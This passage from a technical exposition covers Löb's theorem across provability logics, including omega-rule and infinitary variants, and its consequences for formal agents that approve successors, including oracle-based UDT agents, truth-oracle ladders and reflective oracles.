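- If C proves not-L, it also proves "C proves L". C therefore proves that L is a false theorem of C.

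In both cases, C refutes an instance of its own reflection schema by proving that a particular sentence is both a theorem of C and false. Its proof of Con(C) is therefore no basis for trusting its theorems.

The table compares these theories, using Ax for the ordinary description of PA and Ax* for Feferman's.

| Theory | Definability | What it proves about itself | What it omits or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
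| PA, described by Ax | Σ1 | Not its consistency | Omits Con(PA) |
| PA, described by Ax* | Π1 | Its consistency, but not its Σ1-soundness | Omits Con(PA) and the fact that Ax* covers every axiom |
| PA(Πn), for n above 0 | Πn | Not its consistency | Omits the true Πn+1 sentence Con(PA(Πn)) |
| W, the sentences that both PA(Π1) and V prove | Σ2 | Its consistency, but not its Σ1-soundness | Omits Con(V) |
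| C, the complete theory built from PA and Con(PA) | Δ2 | Its consistency, and that a particular theorem of C is false | Proves that some program halts when it never does |

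## 1985 to 2026: Löb's theorem for infinitely long proofs

The definable theories of the last section have axioms that no program can list, but each of their proofs is still a finite list of formulas. True arithmetic comes from infinite proofs, and Löb's theorem does not apply to it because no formula of arithmetic expresses which sentences have such a proof. Infinite proofs alone are not enough to avoid the theorem, because it holds again if we keep them and move to a language that can describe them.

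### Provability logic

Logicians compare notions of provability in a small formal language with letters for sentences, the usual connectives, and □ for "it is provable that". The logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, has three kinds of axioms: all propositional tautologies, □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and □(□A → A) → □A. The last is Löb's theorem written as a formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, GL extends the basic modal logic K, so its rules are modus ponens and a rule that derives □A from A. The condition D3, □A → □□A, follows from these axioms and rules.

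Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that a formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing its letters with sentences of arithmetic. A second logic, GL*, has the theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A as axioms, but no rule for inferring □A from A. Its theorems are the formulas for which every sentence that results from such a replacement is true. The soundness of PA is therefore part of GL*, which describes the truths about provability in PA, but not of GL, which describes only those that PA can prove.

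### One use of the omega-rule

In *Omega-Consistency and the Diamond* (1980), Boolos calls a sentence ω-provable if PA proves it with one application of the omega-rule. These sentences are the theorems of PA[1], the theory with one layer of the rule. Equivalently, A is ω-provable if PA + ¬A is ω-inconsistent.

In a sequel, *1-Consistency and the Diamond* (1985), Boolos reports that the set of ω-consistent sentences is Π3-complete. The set of ω-provable sentences is therefore Σ3-complete, which means that a Σ3 formula defines it and no simpler formula does. This is because PA[1] proves every true Σ3 sentence and no false ones, so anyone who could decide ω-provability could decide the truth of every Σ3 sentence.

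The sequel also covers 1-provability, or provability in PA from some true Π1 sentence, as in the theory PA(Π1). The set of 1-provable sentences is Σ2-complete. Ordinary provability, 1-provability and ω-provability lie at three different levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, and a program can list the theorems only for the first. Yet Boolos showed that GL is the provability logic of all three, so we cannot tell from principles stated with a single □ whether a theory is enumerable.

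The differences appear when we use several operators at once. Giorgi Japaridze introduced a logic with operators [0], [1], [2] and so on, where [n]A can mean that PA proves A with at most n nested uses of the omega-rule. Each operator obeys the axioms of GL, and two further kinds of axioms connect them whenever m is smaller than n:

- [m]A → [n]A. What is provable with fewer layers is provable with more.
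- ¬[m]A → [n]¬[m]A. If A is not provable with m layers, then n layers are enough to prove that it isn't.

Together these imply [n]([m]A → A), which states that n layers prove reflection for m layers, just as PA[2] proves it for PA[1]. Löb's axiom rules out the corresponding principle for m = n. *A note on restriction rules* (2023) credits Japaridze with proving that this logic, called GLP, is complete for PA in the same sense that GL is. PA therefore proves no principles about finite layers, expressible with these operators, beyond those of GLP.

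### When formulas can describe infinite proofs

Rosser noted in 1937 that second-order arithmetic remains incomplete when we add the omega-rule. Hazen (2002), in *Omega logic references (corrected posting)*, explains that Gödel's proof needs the diagonal lemma and a way to describe proofs, and that both are still available because the set variables let us describe even infinite proofs.

Let T be an enumerable theory that contains ACA₀, a fairly weak system of second-order arithmetic. The axioms of ACA₀ include induction for sets and, for each formula that quantifies only over numbers, an axiom stating that the numbers satisfying the formula form a set. Let T∞ be the set of sentences that T proves with unrestricted use of the omega-rule.

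An omega-model of T is an interpretation in which the axioms of T are true and the numbers are exactly the ordinary natural numbers. Its set variables range over a collection of sets of numbers, not necessarily all such sets. A sentence belongs to T∞ exactly when it is true in every omega-model of T. It is easy to show that every sentence in T∞ is true in every omega-model of T, because all the rules, including the omega-rule, preserve truth in an omega-model.

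For the other direction, we can extend the procedure that builds Schütte's tree. When it reaches "for all sets X, B(X)", it replaces X with an unused set variable. When it reaches "there is a set X such that B(X)", it tries every set variable in turn. It also adds the negations of T's axioms to the lists, one at a time, and ends a path if "n is in U" and "n is not in U" both appear on it for some n and U. If every path ends, the tree gives an omega-proof from T. If some path never ends, let each set variable U stand for the set of numbers n such that "n is in U" does not appear on that path. Every formula on the path is then false, so we have an omega-model in which T's axioms are true and the sentence at the root is false. This model is countable because it has at most one set for each set variable.

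A set of numbers M can code a countable omega-model by coding the sequence of sets in the model, and another set S can list the sentences true in the model. So we can let □A be the formula "for all sets M and S, if S lists the truths of the omega-model coded by M, and S contains the axioms of T, then S contains A". The rest of the formula after "for all sets M and S" quantifies only over numbers, so □A is Π¹₁. It is true exactly when T∞ proves A.

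The three derivability conditions hold for this formula:

- D1. Suppose T∞ proves A, so A is true in every omega-model of T. Let N be one of these models. If N contains sets M and S that satisfy the description in □A according to N, then they really satisfy it, because the description quantifies only over numbers and N has the right numbers. So S contains A. Therefore □A is true in N, and since N could be any omega-model of T, T∞ proves □A.
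- D2. If a list of all the truths of a model contains A → B and A, it also contains B. T can prove this.
- D3. T can carry out the argument for D1 for countable omega-models. Assume □A, and let N be a countable omega-model of T. Any model of T that N contains is also one of the models that □A is about, so A is true in it. Therefore □A is true in N.

Löb's proof now works as before, so T∞ proves □A → A only if it proves A. If A is "0 = 1", then ¬□A means that T has a countable omega-model. If T has an omega-model, T∞ is consistent, so it does not prove this statement. Since T∞ contains every sentence that is true in all omega-models of T, some omega-model of T must satisfy "T has no countable omega-model". This is the incompleteness theorem for omega-models.

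PA with the omega-rule is complete because PA quantifies only over numbers, and the rule covers every number. T∞ also proves every truth about numbers, but it has no similar rule for sets. Its set variables make it possible to define provability in T∞, and they also allow sentences that cannot be proved or disproved with the omega-rule.

The richer language can express the reflection schema that true arithmetic could not. We can write "A is a true sentence of arithmetic" as "some set correctly lists which sentences no more complex than A are true, and it contains A". For each arithmetical sentence A, ACA₀ proves that if A is true in this sense, then A. An agent that reasons in T∞ could therefore trust a successor that reasons in true arithmetic, but not one that also reasons in T∞.

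### What the unrestricted rule does for Weaver's machine

Weaver described a machine that could prove that each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, but could not conclude that A(n) holds for all n. The omega-rule removes this difficulty if T is sound, meaning that its axioms are true when the set variables range over all sets of numbers. Suppose T∞ proves "for all n, A(n) is provable in T∞". Since T is sound, this statement is true, so T∞ proves every A(n). The omega-rule combines these proofs into a proof of "for all n, A(n)".

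But T∞ cannot prove in general that if every instance A(n) is provable, then the universal statement ∀n A(n) is true. If A(n) does not depend on n, this principle is "if A is provable, then A", so by Löb's theorem T∞ proves it only when T∞ proves A.

In another of Weaver's cases, the machine proves "A holds or A is provable" without proving either half. This can still happen in T∞. Let A be the statement that T∞ is consistent. T∞ proves "A holds or A is provable in T∞", because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including A. If T is sound, T∞ proves neither half. By Löb's theorem, T∞ cannot prove A. If it proved that A is provable in T∞, that would be true, so T∞ would prove A.

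### Stronger models and the price of reflection

An omega-model has the right numbers but may have too few sets. Hazen describes how a model may contain an ordering with an infinite descending sequence but not the sequence itself. The ordering then satisfies, in the model, the formula for being a well-order, although it is not one. Models without this defect are β-models, and Andrzej Mostowski introduced another infinitary rule to characterise them.

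The incompleteness theorem also applies when models are required to be β-models. Carl Mummert and Stephen Simpson proved in 2004 that if T has a β-model, then it has one in which "T has no countable β-model" is true. The derivability conditions again explain why. "M codes a β-model" is a Π¹₁ condition, and every β-model gives the correct truth value to Π¹₁ conditions on its own sets. So if this condition is true of a set M in a β-model N, then M really does code a β-model, as the arguments for D1 and D3 require. Mummert and Simpson proved the same result for βn-models, which give the correct truth value to all conditions on their sets with up to n alternating set quantifiers.

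Fernández-Duque describes known results about how much strength a theory gains from reflection for omega-proofs, the axiom schema "if A has an omega-proof, then A", where the proof may use only logic and basic facts about numbers and the sets that A mentions. Over a weak base theory, this schema is equivalent to bar induction, the principle that transfinite induction holds along every well-order for every formula of second-order arithmetic. The connection is natural because the usual argument that omega-proofs are sound is an induction along a well-founded tree.

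The schema "if A is true in every omega-model, then A" is also equivalent to bar induction. Applied to the negation of A, it implies that if A is true, then A has an omega-model. So for each finite set of its axioms, a theory with bar induction proves that the set has an omega-model, just as PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms. But the incompleteness theorem for omega-models implies that the theory cannot prove that all of its axioms together have one.

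### Omega-proofs of transfinite depth

Japaridze's operators cover finitely many nested uses of the omega-rule. Fernández-Duque and Joosten (2018), in *The omega-rule interpretation of transfinite provability logic*, extend them to depths given by any computable ordinal. They start from a theory T that contains ACA₀. A sentence φ is provable at depth λ if one of these conditions holds:

- T proves φ without the omega-rule.
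- There are a formula ψ(x) and a smaller depth ξ such that ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on are all provable at depth ξ, and T proves "if ψ(x) for all x, then φ".

What can be proved depends only on how deeply uses of the omega-rule are nested. Boolos had observed that several uses side by side prove nothing that a single use cannot.

This definition refers to itself at smaller depths, so it must be written as a single formula before a theory can prove anything about it. Fernández-Duque and Joosten use a set X of pairs (λ, φ) as a table of what is provable at each depth. The table is correct if it contains exactly the pairs that the two conditions require. "φ is provable at depth λ" then means that every correct table contains (λ, φ), which is a Π¹₁ statement.

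A weak theory may be unable to prove that a correct table exists. If none existed, every correct table would trivially contain every pair, so every sentence would count as provable at every depth. The statement that T is consistent at depth λ therefore implies that a correct table exists. For the same reason, a theory may be unable to prove that provability at depth 0 is the same as ordinary provability, even though this is true.

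Their main theorem is that GLP with an operator for each ordinal below a given computable ordinal is sound and complete for this interpretation, provided that T meets fairly general conditions. Löb's axiom therefore holds at every depth, finite or infinite, and proofs at each depth can establish reflection for all smaller depths. An agent that reasons at depth ω can approve a successor that reasons at any finite depth, without fixing how many further successors there will be. But if each agent reasons at a smaller depth than its predecessor, the chain must end, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

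*Münchhausen provability* (2019) describes this as the first arithmetical interpretation of GLP beyond the finite operators. It also points out that, although several systems of second-order arithmetic are equivalent to reflection principles for omega-proofs, this interpretation did not yield the finer relations between their consistency statements. Reading [n] as provability from true sentences of a given complexity works better for finite n, but the omega-rule extends more easily to infinite depths.

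### Infinitely long formulas

In all these theories, each formula is finite even when the proofs are infinite. *Infinitary provability logic* (Mojtahedi, Pakhomov and Soldà, 2026) also allows infinitely long formulas, which can join infinitely many formulas with "and" or "or", as in "x = 0 or x = 1 or x = 2 or …". The difficulty is choosing which infinite formulas to allow so that the theory can still describe its own formulas and proofs.

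They choose the formulas that belong to an admissible set A, which serves as a small universe of sets. A contains every member of its members and satisfies Kripke–Platek set theory (KP), a theory that is weak but strong enough to develop a generalised form of computability. A collection of members of A counts as enumerable if a Σ1 formula defines it over A. Confirming that something belongs to the collection is then like searching A for a witness, as a program searches through the numbers.

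The smallest admissible set consists of the hereditarily finite sets, which are finite, have only finite members, and so on. Each can be coded as a natural number, so over this admissible set the generalised notion is ordinary enumerability. Larger admissible sets can contain the set of all natural numbers. One of these is built in stages indexed by the computable ordinals, and the sets of numbers enumerable over it are exactly the Π¹₁ sets. Provability in T∞ is a Π¹₁ property, so the theorems of T∞ are enumerable in this generalised sense, although no program can list them.

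The language L[A] has a constant for every member of A. Its formulas are themselves members of A, so each one already has a name in the language and does not need a code number. The base theory KP[A] consists of the axioms of KP and three kinds of axioms about particular members of A:

- "a is a member of b", whenever this is true.
- "a is not a member of b", whenever this is true.
- "If x is a member of a, then x is one of the following", followed by a list of all the members of a, which may be infinite.

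The last kind lets us derive the omega-rule when A contains the set of natural numbers. Suppose that B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on are theorems. A rule for infinite "and" combines them into one formula, and by the axiom, every natural number is 0, or 1, or 2, and so on. Together these imply that B(x) holds for every natural number x.

The axioms of a theory in this setting must be enumerable over A. The theorems form the smallest class that contains the axioms and is closed under the rules, where the rule for infinite "and" applies only to sets of formulas that belong to A. Robin Gandy proved that a Σ1 formula can replace an inductive definition of this kind, so the provability predicate is Σ1, as it is for PA.

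Mojtahedi and colleagues then prove the derivability conditions for every such theory T that contains KP[A]. The proof uses a generalised class of Σ1 formulas, which may also contain infinite conjunctions and disjunctions.

- D1. The axioms about particular members of A are enough to prove every true sentence in the generalised class. To show this, one builds up the sentence step by step and uses the rule for infinite "and" where an ordinary proof would use the rule for two formulas. If T proves a sentence φ, then "T proves φ" is a true sentence in this class, so T proves it.
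- D2. The definition of provability includes closure under the usual rule of inference, and T can prove that the defining formula has this property.
- D3. T can carry out the proof of D1 by treating its whole universe as the admissible set. It therefore proves "if φ, then φ is provable" for every φ in the generalised class, including sentences that say something is provable.

The diagonal lemma holds too. Its proof uses a function that substitutes a formula's name into the formula itself, and KP[A] proves that this function always has a value. Löb's theorem then follows exactly as in arithmetic, and T also proves the corresponding formula, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

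In GL, □φ and □ψ together imply □(φ and ψ). The infinite version needs a separate axiom: if every formula in a set Φ in A is provable, then so is the infinite conjunction of those formulas. T can also prove this axiom. T can therefore infer "the conjunction of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on is provable" from "each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on is provable", but by Löb's theorem it cannot always then infer the conjunction itself.

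Adding this principle and the infinite rules for "and" and "or" to GL gives an infinitary provability logic. T proves every theorem of this logic under every translation of its letters into sentences of L[A]. Mojtahedi and colleagues adapt Solovay's proof to find out whether the logic is complete, as GL is for PA.

Solovay's method starts from a Kripke model in which a given modal formula fails. Such a model is a set of points connected by arrows, and □A is true at a point if A is true at every point that its arrows lead to. The method then defines a function within the theory that moves along the arrows. Whenever the function finds a proof that it will not stay at some point ahead, it moves to that point. The method uses statements about where the function stops to translate the modal formula into a sentence that the theory does not prove.

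The function has to examine proofs in order. In PA, proofs are numbers, so they already have an order. Over an admissible set, proofs can be arbitrary sets, so T must prove that all sets can be listed along the ordinals. Mojtahedi and colleagues also need the admissible set to contain the required Kripke model. They meet both requirements by taking A to be a suitable countable stage of Gödel's constructible universe, which is built by repeatedly adding definable subsets. T must contain an axiom that every set is constructible, and it must not prove any false sentence in the generalised class.

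Under these conditions, if T proves every translation of a modal formula, the formula is a theorem of a second system, which allows some proofs with infinite paths. So the true infinitary provability logic lies between the two systems. Mojtahedi and colleagues do not know whether the systems prove the same formulas, or whether the second is sound for provability, so they do not yet have a full counterpart to Solovay's theorem. They also ask whether every admissible set has an enumerable theory that represents all functions computable over that set, as Robinson arithmetic does for ordinary computable functions. The answer is relevant to how weak a theory can be and still satisfy the diagonal lemma.

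None of these open questions affects Löb's theorem, which holds for every admissible set A and every theory that contains KP[A] and is enumerable over A. Some of these theories cannot be enumerated by any program, even one with an oracle for a fixed level of the arithmetical hierarchy. But a larger admissible set extends enumerability along with the available proofs, so provability remains Σ1 over A and the derivability conditions still hold. Like true arithmetic, the set of all sentences of L[A] that are true in A is not covered by the theorem, because Tarski's argument shows that no formula of L[A] defines it.

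## 2011 to 2025: agents with oracles

An agent that acts on a theory's theorems needs an oracle to find them if no program can list them. How much the oracle helps the agent trust a successor depends on which questions the oracle answers and whether those questions can be about machines that use the same oracle.

### Successors with weaker theories

Without an oracle, an agent that acts only on proofs can still trust successors that reason in weaker theories. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a chain of theories, each adding reflection for the one below. For example, let T0 be PA, and let Tn+1 be Tn with uniform reflection for Tn. Then Tn+1 proves "for every action b, if Tn proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G". An agent that reasons in T5 can approve a successor that reasons in T4, which can approve one that reasons in T3. The chain ends at T0 because PA does not prove reflection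 for PA.

Each step down also reduces the mathematics the successor can prove. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term, replacing every 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after that, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps to reach 0. For each starting number, PA can prove that the sequence reaches 0, but it cannot prove the general statement that all Goodstein sequences reach 0. T1 can prove the general statement, but if an agent that reasons in T1 builds a successor that reasons in T0, the successor cannot.

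Extending the chain of theories through infinite ordinals and starting it at a higher one delays its end but does not prevent it. The same is true of agents that use omega-proofs of transfinite depth.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rejected oracles as a solution, remarking that an account of intelligence that needs a halting oracle requires too much. That is a good reason not to base a design on one, but studying agents with oracles still helps to show whether the chain of weaker successors comes from the limits of computation.

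### An oracle that finds proofs

Vladimir Slepnev described an agent with a halting oracle in a 2011 forum post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, based on an idea he had developed with Vladimir Nesov. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its program everywhere it runs.

The post's example is Newcomb's problem. A program U represents the world and contains the agent's program A, which outputs 1 to take only the second box or 2 to take both. The first box holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if A outputs 1, and nothing otherwise. U runs A twice, once to fill the boxes and once to determine which boxes the agent takes.

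A uses the oracle only to find out what a formal system S, such as PA, can prove. It has three steps:

1. If S proves, for some action a, that A does not output a, output a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, look for a payoff u such that S proves "if A outputs a, then U pays u". Give up if some action has none.
3. Output the action with the highest payoff found.

The first step prevents A from rejecting the better action because of an irrelevant proof. Without it, this could happen if S proved that A does not output 1, because S would then also prove "if A outputs 1, then U pays nothing", a conditional that is true only because its "if" part is false. With the first step, A would respond to a proof that it does not output 1 by outputting 1, and S would have proved a falsehood. So if S is sound, no such proof exists. S does prove the intended conditionals, with payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000,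 directly from the code of U. It proves no other payoffs, since two different payoffs for one action would imply that A does not take that action. A therefore outputs 1.

This argument assumes that S is sound, and it cannot be carried out in S. If S proved that it has no proof of some sentence, it would prove its own consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. S cannot even prove that A outputs 1, because it would then also prove that A does not output 2, and A would then output 2.

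The oracle makes the agent uncomputable, but S is still enumerable. Suppose the agent considers building a successor that acts on proofs in S. With the oracle, the agent can check whether S proves that b achieves G. But to approve the successor in advance, the agent still needs S to prove "if S proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G", and Löb's theorem still applies to S.

The same oracle could do more if the agent used its answers as axioms. Let θ be a true Π1 sentence. PA does not prove that θ is false, and the oracle can report this. PA proves "if θ is false, then PA proves that θ is false", so θ follows from the report. Adding all the oracle's correct reports to PA therefore gives PA(Π1), which is PA with every true Π1 sentence as an axiom, a theory whose theorems no program can list.

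### A ladder of truth oracles

Stronger oracles settle the truth of more complex sentences. Let agent 0 reason in PA, and for each n above 0, let agent n reason in PA(Πn), using an oracle that answers all Πn questions. Emil Post's theorem about oracles implies that a program with this oracle can list the theorems of PA(Πn).

Agent n + 1 can affirm that agent n's theory is consistent. Chao and Seraji show why by writing the consistency statement in an equivalent form: for all s, t and u, if s is a conjunction of axioms of PA and t is a true Πn sentence, then u does not code a proof of a contradiction from s and t. The condition "t is a true Πn sentence" is itself Πn, but it is in the "if" part, which turns "for all" into "there is" and makes its contribution Σn. The "for all" at the front then makes the whole sentence Πn+1. Since the sentence is true, it is an axiom of PA(Πn+1).

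To approve agent n as a successor, agent n + 1 needs reflection as well as consistency. For every sentence A, PA(Πn+1) proves either A or the true Πn+1 sentence "PA(Πn) does not prove A". Agent n + 1 therefore has the reflection schema for PA(Πn), just as PA with two layers of the omega-rule has it for PA with one. When the successor has finitely many possible actions, agent n + 1 can combine the instances of reflection for all of them.

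If there are infinitely many possible actions, a single sentence has to cover them all, and whether an agent can prove it depends on the complexity of the goal. Suppose that "b achieves G" is Πn+1 for every b. If PA(Πn) proved a false sentence of this form, it would also prove the negation, which is a true Σn+1 sentence, and would be inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument for all b at once, so agent n + 1 can derive the general sentence from Con(PA(Πn)). More complex goals may require an agent numbered higher than n + 1.

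No agent on the ladder can prove its own theory consistent, because PA(Πn) meets the derivability conditions for every n. Löb's theorem also prevents agent n from approving a successor on the same rung, unless it can already prove that the successor's actions achieve the goal. An agent can therefore trust only agents on lower rungs, as in the chain of enumerable theories.

A successor can keep its builder's oracle, but not its theory. For example, an agent could reason in PA(Πn) with the reflection schema for PA(Πn) added. A program with agent n's oracle can also list the theorems of this stronger theory, so the new agent can approve agent n without using a stronger oracle. But the stronger theory does not prove its own reflection schema either, so at every level each successor still needs a weaker theory than its builder, as in the original chain.

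### An agent with every arithmetical truth

An agent whose oracle answers every question of arithmetic can reason in true arithmetic. It can approve agent n for every n. More generally, it can approve a successor whose relevant judgements have bounded complexity, because a partial truth predicate covers those judgements.

A formula of arithmetic can describe what agent n's program does with its oracle, because a formula can define that oracle's answers. The behavior of an agent with the full truth oracle is harder to describe, because no formula of arithmetic defines all of that oracle's answers. Suppose such an agent receives the code of a sentence and performs b exactly when the sentence is true. In each case, a single answer settles what the agent does. But a formula of arithmetic that described its behavior in all cases would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

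An agent that reasons in true arithmetic therefore has no general way to state, let alone prove, that a successor with the same oracle will achieve its goal. Adding a truth predicate would let the agent describe such a successor, but the same problem would recur in the larger language.

Suppose we ignore this difficulty and specify an agent that performs an action exactly when it is true that performing it implies the goal. Let b be the sentence "the agent performs the action" and G the sentence "the goal is achieved". The specification is:

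b ↔ (b → G)

If b were false, "b → G" would be true, because its "if" part would be false. The agent would then perform the action, making b true. So b must be true. By the specification, "b → G" is then true as well, and G follows.

So if an agent meets the specification, G is true, whatever G is. If G is "2 + 2 = 5", no agent meets it. This is Curry's paradox with an action in place of the self-referential sentence. The argument uses only propositional logic, and it holds however the agent finds out whether "b → G" is true.

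The ladder avoids this contradiction because agent n's oracle cannot settle every question about the programs that use it, by Turing's argument about oracle machines.

An agent that acts on provability also avoids the contradiction. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* describes an agent that acts (b) if and only if it can prove that acting implies the goal (G), written b ↔ □(b → G). Suppose that G is false and the theory is sound. If the theory proved "b → G", the agent would act and G would be true. So there is no such proof, and the agent does not act. The unprovable "b → G" is then true, but only because b is false.

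This agent acts only when its theory proves the goal itself. If the theory proves "b → G", then by D1 it also proves □(b → G), which is equivalent to b, so it proves b and therefore G. The agent can still bring about a goal that depends on its action. For example, if G is "the agent performs the action", then "b → G" is trivially provable, so the agent acts and achieves the goal.

### Reflective oracles

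Truth oracles give definite answers but cannot answer every question about the machines that use them. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced a kind of oracle that can answer certain questions about the machines that use it, because some of its answers are random.

They wanted to model agents that can predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that know each other's code. If each simulates the other, neither simulation ends. A halting oracle does not solve the problem, because a machine with one can predict ordinary programs but cannot in general predict another machine with the same oracle.

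A query to a reflective oracle consists of a machine M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. M can flip coins and can query the oracle itself. Roughly, the query asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the oracle must follow these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
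- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer 0 or 1, at random if necessary.

The third rule makes self-reference possible. A machine can query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the machine would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would be wrong too. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, and the third rule allows the random answer. Every reflective oracle must answer this query with 0 and 1 equally often.

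The same thing happens with the action that forces its own goal. Let N be a machine that outputs 1 if "b → G" is true and 0 otherwise, and let the agent act whenever the oracle answers 1 to the query about N with p = 0.99. If G is true, N always outputs 1 and the agent always acts. If G is false, N outputs 1 exactly when the agent does not act. The only consistent solution is then for the agent to act 1% of the time, which makes "b → G" true with probability exactly 0.99. The agent now exists even when G is false, but it sometimes acts even though the goal fails.

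### Why such an oracle exists

An oracle for all queries has to satisfy infinitely many conditions at once, many of which refer to each other. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

The proof considers every possible way to assign two kinds of numbers between 0 and 1. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query. The other gives, for each machine in each state, a proposed probability that it will eventually output 1. Most assignments are inconsistent, so the proof defines which assignments count as corrections of a given one:

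- For a query about M and p, compare M's proposed probability with p. The corrected probability that the oracle answers 1 is 1 if M's probability is larger and 0 if it is smaller. If they are equal, any value is allowed.
- If a machine's next step is an ordinary calculation, its corrected probability is the proposed probability for the next state.
- If the next step is a coin flip or a query, its corrected probability is the average for the two possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is.
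- If the machine has halted, its corrected probability is 1 if it output 1 and 0 if it output 0.

A reflective oracle comes from an assignment that is one of its own corrections. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an assignment exists. The theorem requires the possible corrections of each assignment to form a non-empty convex set, so any weighted average of two corrections is also a correction. It also requires that if a sequence of assignments and a sequence of their corrections both converge, the limit of the corrections is a correction of the limit assignment. The oracle's answers must be allowed to be random, because otherwise the corrected answer would jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and the machine that contradicts the oracle would leave no fixed point.

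The proof also covers machines that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts. The oracle can assign M some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5 of outputting 1, and the remaining probability to 0. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) calls the resulting probabilities the completion of M with respect to the oracle. They add up to 1, although M may produce no output.

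### What an agent can do with the answers

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u0 and u1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine E that outputs 1 with probability (u1 − u0 + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle about E with p = 1/2 and performs the action whose number is the answer. For example, if u1 is 0.6 and u0 is 0.4, E outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and the agent performs action 1.

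E computes these utilities by simulating a world that may contain other agents of the same kind. The simulation ends because each agent makes only one query. When several such agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, each agent chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. Conversely, for any equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

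The method also applies to an agent's successors. A successor that uses the same oracle is another machine in the simulated world, so the agent can compare building it with other actions. The agent can do this without giving the successor a weaker oracle or knowing in advance what the successor will do.

This trust differs from the kind that Löb's theorem limits. The agent learns which action has the higher expected utility, but it does not prove that every action of its successor achieves the goal. The argument also assumes that the oracle is reflective. Certainty is harder to obtain than high probability. If a successor succeeds with probability 1, the oracle must answer 1 to the query with p = 0.999 but may answer 0 to the query with p = 1. A reflective oracle can even answer 0 to every query with p = 1.

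### Approximating a reflective oracle

The fixed-point proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce, for each query, a sequence of estimates that converges to the oracle's answer probability. However, there is no general way to tell how close the latest estimate is.

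The program lists all queries in some order and searches through partial oracles. A partial oracle at stage k covers the first k queries and gives each an answer probability that is a multiple of 1/2^k. The program checks it by running the machines in those queries for k steps, counting only outputs that are guaranteed despite the remaining uncertainty about the oracle's answers. If these outputs violate a rule, the program rejects the partial oracle. Otherwise it looks for a more precise one at stage k + 1 and, if it finds none, returns to an earlier stage and tries another choice.

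Each stage has finitely many choices, so the program can revise the choice at each stage only finitely often. It never runs out of choices, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded values pass every check. The choice at each stage therefore eventually stops changing, and together the choices converge to a reflective oracle.

No program can use this oracle to decide which programs halt, even if it is allowed an error probability just below 1/2. If one could, queries with p = 1/2 would give definite and correct answers about halting. Since the oracle is limit-computable, a machine could use these to compute any of the oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3. It could then compute the oracle's answer to "does this machine output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?" and output the opposite. The machine's output would be certain, so the oracle's answer would have to be certain and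 correct, but the machine's output would make that answer wrong.

This reflective oracle is therefore weaker than the halting oracle, which is enough for agent 1. Agents that use the reflective oracle can reason about other agents that use it because it answers a different kind of question, and answers randomly where a definite answer would lead to contradiction.

### Learning about agents of the same kind

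Leike and colleagues used the oracle to solve a problem in game theory. A Bayesian player starts with probabilities for the other players' strategies and updates them as the game goes on. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who know the rules of a repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives the others' actual strategies positive probability, a "grain of truth". It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. A Bayesian player usually needs more computing power than the players it considers, so its own strategy falls outside the class, much as each agent on the ladder can vouch only for agents below it.

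With a reflective oracle, the class can contain every strategy that a machine with that oracle can carry out, including every computable strategy. An agent needs only the same oracle to compute probabilities over the class and choose a best response, so its own strategy also belongs to the class.

Randomness again makes this possible. John Nachbar had proved that no class of strategies can satisfy several natural conditions at once. One condition is that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions the random one might take. The new class violates this condition. It contains a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle about the t-th machine on a list of all machines and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class comes from some machine on the list, so in some round it takes an action that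 this strategy cannot take in that round.

A grain of truth is not enough if the players do not know what game they are playing. Suppose one player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the time, so the second could do better by changing. But if both started out nearly certain that any deviation leads to zero reward forever, neither will try anything else and discover the mistake. Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a possible environment at random according to its beliefs, follows the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then picks again.

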